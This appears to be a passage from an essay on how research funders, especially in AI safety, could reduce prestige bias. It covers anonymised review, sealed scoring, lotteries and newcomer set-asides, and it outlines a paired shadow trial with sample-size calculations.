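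Anonymity cannot remove differences that show in the text. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, found that women applying to the Gates Foundation got significantly lower scores than men even though reviewers did not see names, and that the topics of the proposals did not explain the gap.

The earlier model of reputation gives a rough estimate of how much project quality a funder loses by hiding affiliations. Suppose again that the two groups are equally large, with average quality of 0.5 and 0, and that the funder supports 7.5% of applications. If it weighs affiliation correctly, the projects it picks have an average quality of 1.66. If it sees only the proposals, the average is 1.65, and the outsiders' share of grants rises from 20% to 34%. Affiliation adds so little because applicants within each group differ far more than the two groups do. If proposals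 are much harder to judge (a noise variance of 3), hiding affiliations lowers the average from 1.30 to 1.24.

### Scores sealed until all are in

Evaluators can score alone and see their colleagues' scores only when everyone has finished. This stops one person's reaction to a famous employer from spreading to the others, though each evaluator can still react to the name. In the earlier example of three fund managers, sealed scores would have halved the employer's effect on the average.

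The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has sealed its panel members' votes in this way since 2022. Its panels still discuss proposals, so an eminent member can sway the others. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested hiding reviewers' identities from one another during discussions of papers and found small but significant benefits.

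Sealing scores until every evaluator has submitted one costs little money, but the group has to wait for its slowest member, and nobody can save time by reading a colleague's verdict first. A lead evaluator could still share factual notes while keeping the score private.

### Written criteria and work samples

A funder can state in advance which criteria it will score and how much each one counts. This leaves less room for a general impression of the applicant to affect the score.

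The SNSF changed its CV format in 2022, so that applicants describe a few major achievements instead of listing all their publications. According to CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the SNSF commissioned, 73% of external reviewers found the new format useful, but only 37% of panel members did. Many panel members still looked up publication lists, and leaving information off a form achieves little if evaluators want it and can easily find it. Some panel members were also unsure how much each criterion should count towards the final score. UKRI now plans to test fixed weights for each criterion.

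The Long-Term Future Fund's evaluators cited earlier work most often, and work samples give newcomers a way to supply it. An applicant in formal verification could submit a short Lean proof, which a computer checks the same way regardless of who wrote it. An alignment researcher could analyse a small model, though someone would have to mark the analysis without knowing who wrote it. No published trial seems to have tested work samples in research funding.

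The main drawback of work samples is the time they take applicants. In a German scheme described below, applicants reported spending about 39 hours on a full proposal, and their collaborators another 33. A funder could ask only shortlisted people for a sample and pay them for it. Language models can also do much of a take-home exercise, so the funder may need to add a short interview, which would reveal the applicant's identity.

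### Money set aside for first-time applicants

Reserving part of the budget for newcomers weakens the Matthew effect, because they don't compete with established names for that money. Differences in prestige among newcomers remain, since a first-time applicant from Stanford still has a better-known affiliation than most.

Indirect evidence comes from NERC, Britain's environmental research council, which in 2023 merged its competition for new investigators into a general one called Pushing the Frontiers. The share of applicants in their thirties fell from 30% to 24%, and UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) suggests this was likely because the special provision had ended. Their share of awards did not fall (25% before, 27% after). The old scheme may have attracted more young applicants without producing more young winners, although the number of awards was small.

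In the model, the loss of quality is again small. If the newcomers are the weaker group and the funder reserves a third of the grants for them, instead of the fifth they would otherwise win, average quality falls from 1.66 to 1.65. The loss is larger if few good newcomers apply and the funder feels obliged to spend the reserve anyway. But the funder learns how outsiders perform, which it cannot learn by rejecting them.

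### Lotteries above a quality line

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the winners are drawn at random from those. Applicants' names can still influence reviewers when they choose which proposals enter the draw.

A lottery removes more bias when more applicants qualify for it. In the earlier example, outsiders lost a third of their grants to a bias of a fifth of a standard deviation when the funder supported the top 7.5%. If the funder instead draws lots among everyone above a line that 60% of other applicants reach, 52% of outsiders reach it, and they lose 13% of their grants.

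The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, awards grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among the roughly 60% of applicants who pass its quality check. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% after the lottery began in 2022. Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders, so a large part of the increase in awards came from the change in who applied. The share of awards going to independent researchers and universities outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%, which could be chance.

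Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation…*, used the British Academy's fellowship schemes to help isolate the lottery's effect. They found about 500 extra applicants a year, with increases both at the research-intensive Russell Group universities and elsewhere. Emond works for the Academy. The extra demand makes awards harder to win, and only 18% of the 1,200 applications in the 2025 round succeeded (British Academy, 2025).

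The SNSF estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is and draws lots only among those too close to the funding line to separate. CultureBase found that about 6% of submitted proposals entered the draw. About 3% of ranked proposals entered the draw but would have won under a simple ranking by average score, and about 4% entered it but would have lost. A draw this narrow can't do much to reduce the effect of prestige. The SNSF also lost some trust, because several panel members believed that chance decided a quarter to a third of grants.

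NERC's Pushing the Frontiers also chooses by lottery among proposals just below the top band. Gaps in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were about half as large as in the schemes it replaced, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Part of the improvement was luck, since the ethnicity gap was about 9 percentage points and a more typical draw would have left about 12. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals would have changed little, because panels had already rated fewer proposals from the under-represented groups as fundable. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* concludes that there is not enough evidence to call partial randomisation highly effective.

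A wide draw lowers the winners' average quality more when scores predict quality better. Applicants in the top 7.5% score on average 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, while those in the top 60% score 0.64 above it. If scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, as in the earlier model, replacing the ranking with the draw lowers the winners' average quality by 0.88 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.2, the loss is 0.25.

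Review scores seem to carry some information, even about rejected work. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) compared ways of accepting a few more papers from 10,625 that ICLR had rejected. Papers with the highest average scores later got more citations than papers chosen at random. When the extra places came to 10% of the accepted papers, those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as the random choices and 7.75 percentile points worse than those chosen by average score. This weakens the case for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's approach and for regranting, which both rely on a single enthusiast. But Wang had to infer enthusiasm from scores, and a regrantor who knows the applicant may have better reasons for being enthusiastic.

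The usual partial lottery also has a sharp cutoff, because everyone inside the band has the same chance and everyone below it has none. Using real reviews, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. A one-point bonus for a famous name could therefore still decide whether an applicant gets funded. They propose making the chance rise in a straight line with the score. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

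A German foundation for innovation in higher education held a lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest of at most 1,500 characters, drew 500 at random and invited full proposals, of which it funded 152. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that women won 47% of the awards in the two lottery years, compared with 38% under the earlier first-come, first-served system. It estimates that the process cost 68% less than full review of every proposal. Sören Krach acknowledged in *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (Times Higher Education, 2025) that drawing 500 from 5,000 may miss some great ideas. An AI safety funder with a few dozen outstanding applicants would lose most of them if it drew a similar share.

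### Objections from AI safety

Even with names removed, evaluators in such a small field would recognise many authors. They could still favour the groups they recognise, and an applicant nobody can place is probably unknown. Anonymity may still help newcomers. In the finance experiment by Huber and colleagues, the anonymous version of the paper did better than the one under the novice's name. A funder could make applicants harder to recognise by first asking for a one-page idea without references.

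Some projects need people the funder trusts. For example, a team testing whether someone could fool the sensors that verify an AI treaty will learn things it should not publish. The funder has reason to check whether such applicants are trustworthy, but it can do so after ranking the proposals. People who did not score the proposal could approve or reject the applicant and record why. UKRI plans in-person checks, such as interviews, for its higher-risk awards. A check that depends on references will again favour the well connected, so a funder might offer an unknown applicant a smaller, supervised first grant instead of a refusal.

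Track record may also be the best predictor available. If all applicants in the model come from one group and an applicant's record is as informative as the proposal, a funder that ignores the record picks projects with an average quality of 1.33 instead of 1.54. That loss is more than ten times as large as the loss from hiding affiliations. This is a strong objection to keeping applicants anonymous throughout, but a weak one to hiding their employers at the first stage. Nobody has published data on how well track records predict success in AI safety, and a good record partly reflects earlier grants.

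For invited grants, the closest substitute is to announce the gap the funder wants to fill and take applications for a few weeks before approaching anyone. Coefficient Giving approved Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, and this step would have more than doubled that time.

### A trial that a funder could run

The obvious trial would randomly assign applications to named or anonymous review and compare how many outsiders get funded. Suppose anonymity raises their funding rate from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each arm needs:

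n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 683

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two arms together need 1,366 applications. These must all come from outsiders, because a fixed budget can't raise everyone's funding rate. The whole grantmaking.ai round had 581 applications. An experiment that split them in half could reliably have detected only a rise in the funding rate from 10% to about 18%.

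Scoring each application twice, with and without the name, needs far fewer. A score contains more information than a yes or no, especially when nine in ten answers are no. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise from 10% to 15% is equivalent to a shift of 0.245 standard deviations, so comparing scores takes 262 applications per arm. If the same applications serve in both arms, the differences between strong and weak proposals also cancel out:

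n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) ÷ 0.245²

Here r is the correlation between two sets of scores for the same applications. The Metascience Unit measured the consistency of average scores at 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. Using 0.4 for r gives 157 applications.

| Design | Applications from outsiders | Reviews, at three per version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate arms, comparing funding rates | 1,366 | 4,098 |
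| Separate arms, comparing scores | 524 | 1,572 |
| Each application scored both ways | 157 | 942 |

The figure of 157 assumes that hiding names has no other effect. But reviewers may be harsher on everyone when they can't see names, as they were at the *American Economic Review*. The funder should therefore test whether hiding names changes the gap between outsiders and insiders, which takes about 314 applications from each group, or 628 in all. The trial of funding rates would also need insiders, for a total of 2,732 applications if they made up half the pool.

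The funder could run the paired trial alongside a normal round:

1. Applicants submit a normal version and one without names, employers or references to "our earlier work".
2. Staff sort applicants into groups by a rule fixed in advance.
3. The funder randomly assigns six evaluators to each application. Three score the normal version and three the anonymous one, without seeing one another's scores.
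4. The anonymous reviewers then guess who applied, which measures the leak.
5. The funder makes its grants from the normal scores, as usual.

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, call this kind of test a "shadow experiment" because it doesn't affect any real decision. The funder could also use the same scores to calculate what a lottery would have done. The main burden is evaluators' time. Reviewers in the German scheme spent about 1.9 hours on each proposal, so 1,884 extra reviews would take nearly 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. That is a lot for a small fund, but a large funder or several small ones together could manage it.

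The trial would not show whether anonymous reviewers choose better projects. Stafford and colleagues calculated that a similar test of a lottery in a British health programme would need 660 applications in each arm to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final results would arrive around year 17.

### What funders would have to publish

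Before the round opens, the funder should publish its definition of an outsider and the comparison it will treat as the main result, so that it can't later choose whichever comparison looks best. After the round, independent researchers would need one record per application, with the applicant's group, all six scores, a code for each evaluator, the guesses about identity and the decision. The funder should also commit to publishing the result even if names make no difference.

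In a small field, exact scores combined with a country and a career stage could identify a rejected applicant. UKRI's *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment* replaces the names of scorers and funding calls with codes, and UKRI rounds the counts in its NERC analysis. An AI safety funder could publish only the score differences for each group and share the full records with outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement. To test whether anonymous scores predict success better, the funder would also need later results for rejected projects, so it would have to ask applicants at the start for permission to follow their work.
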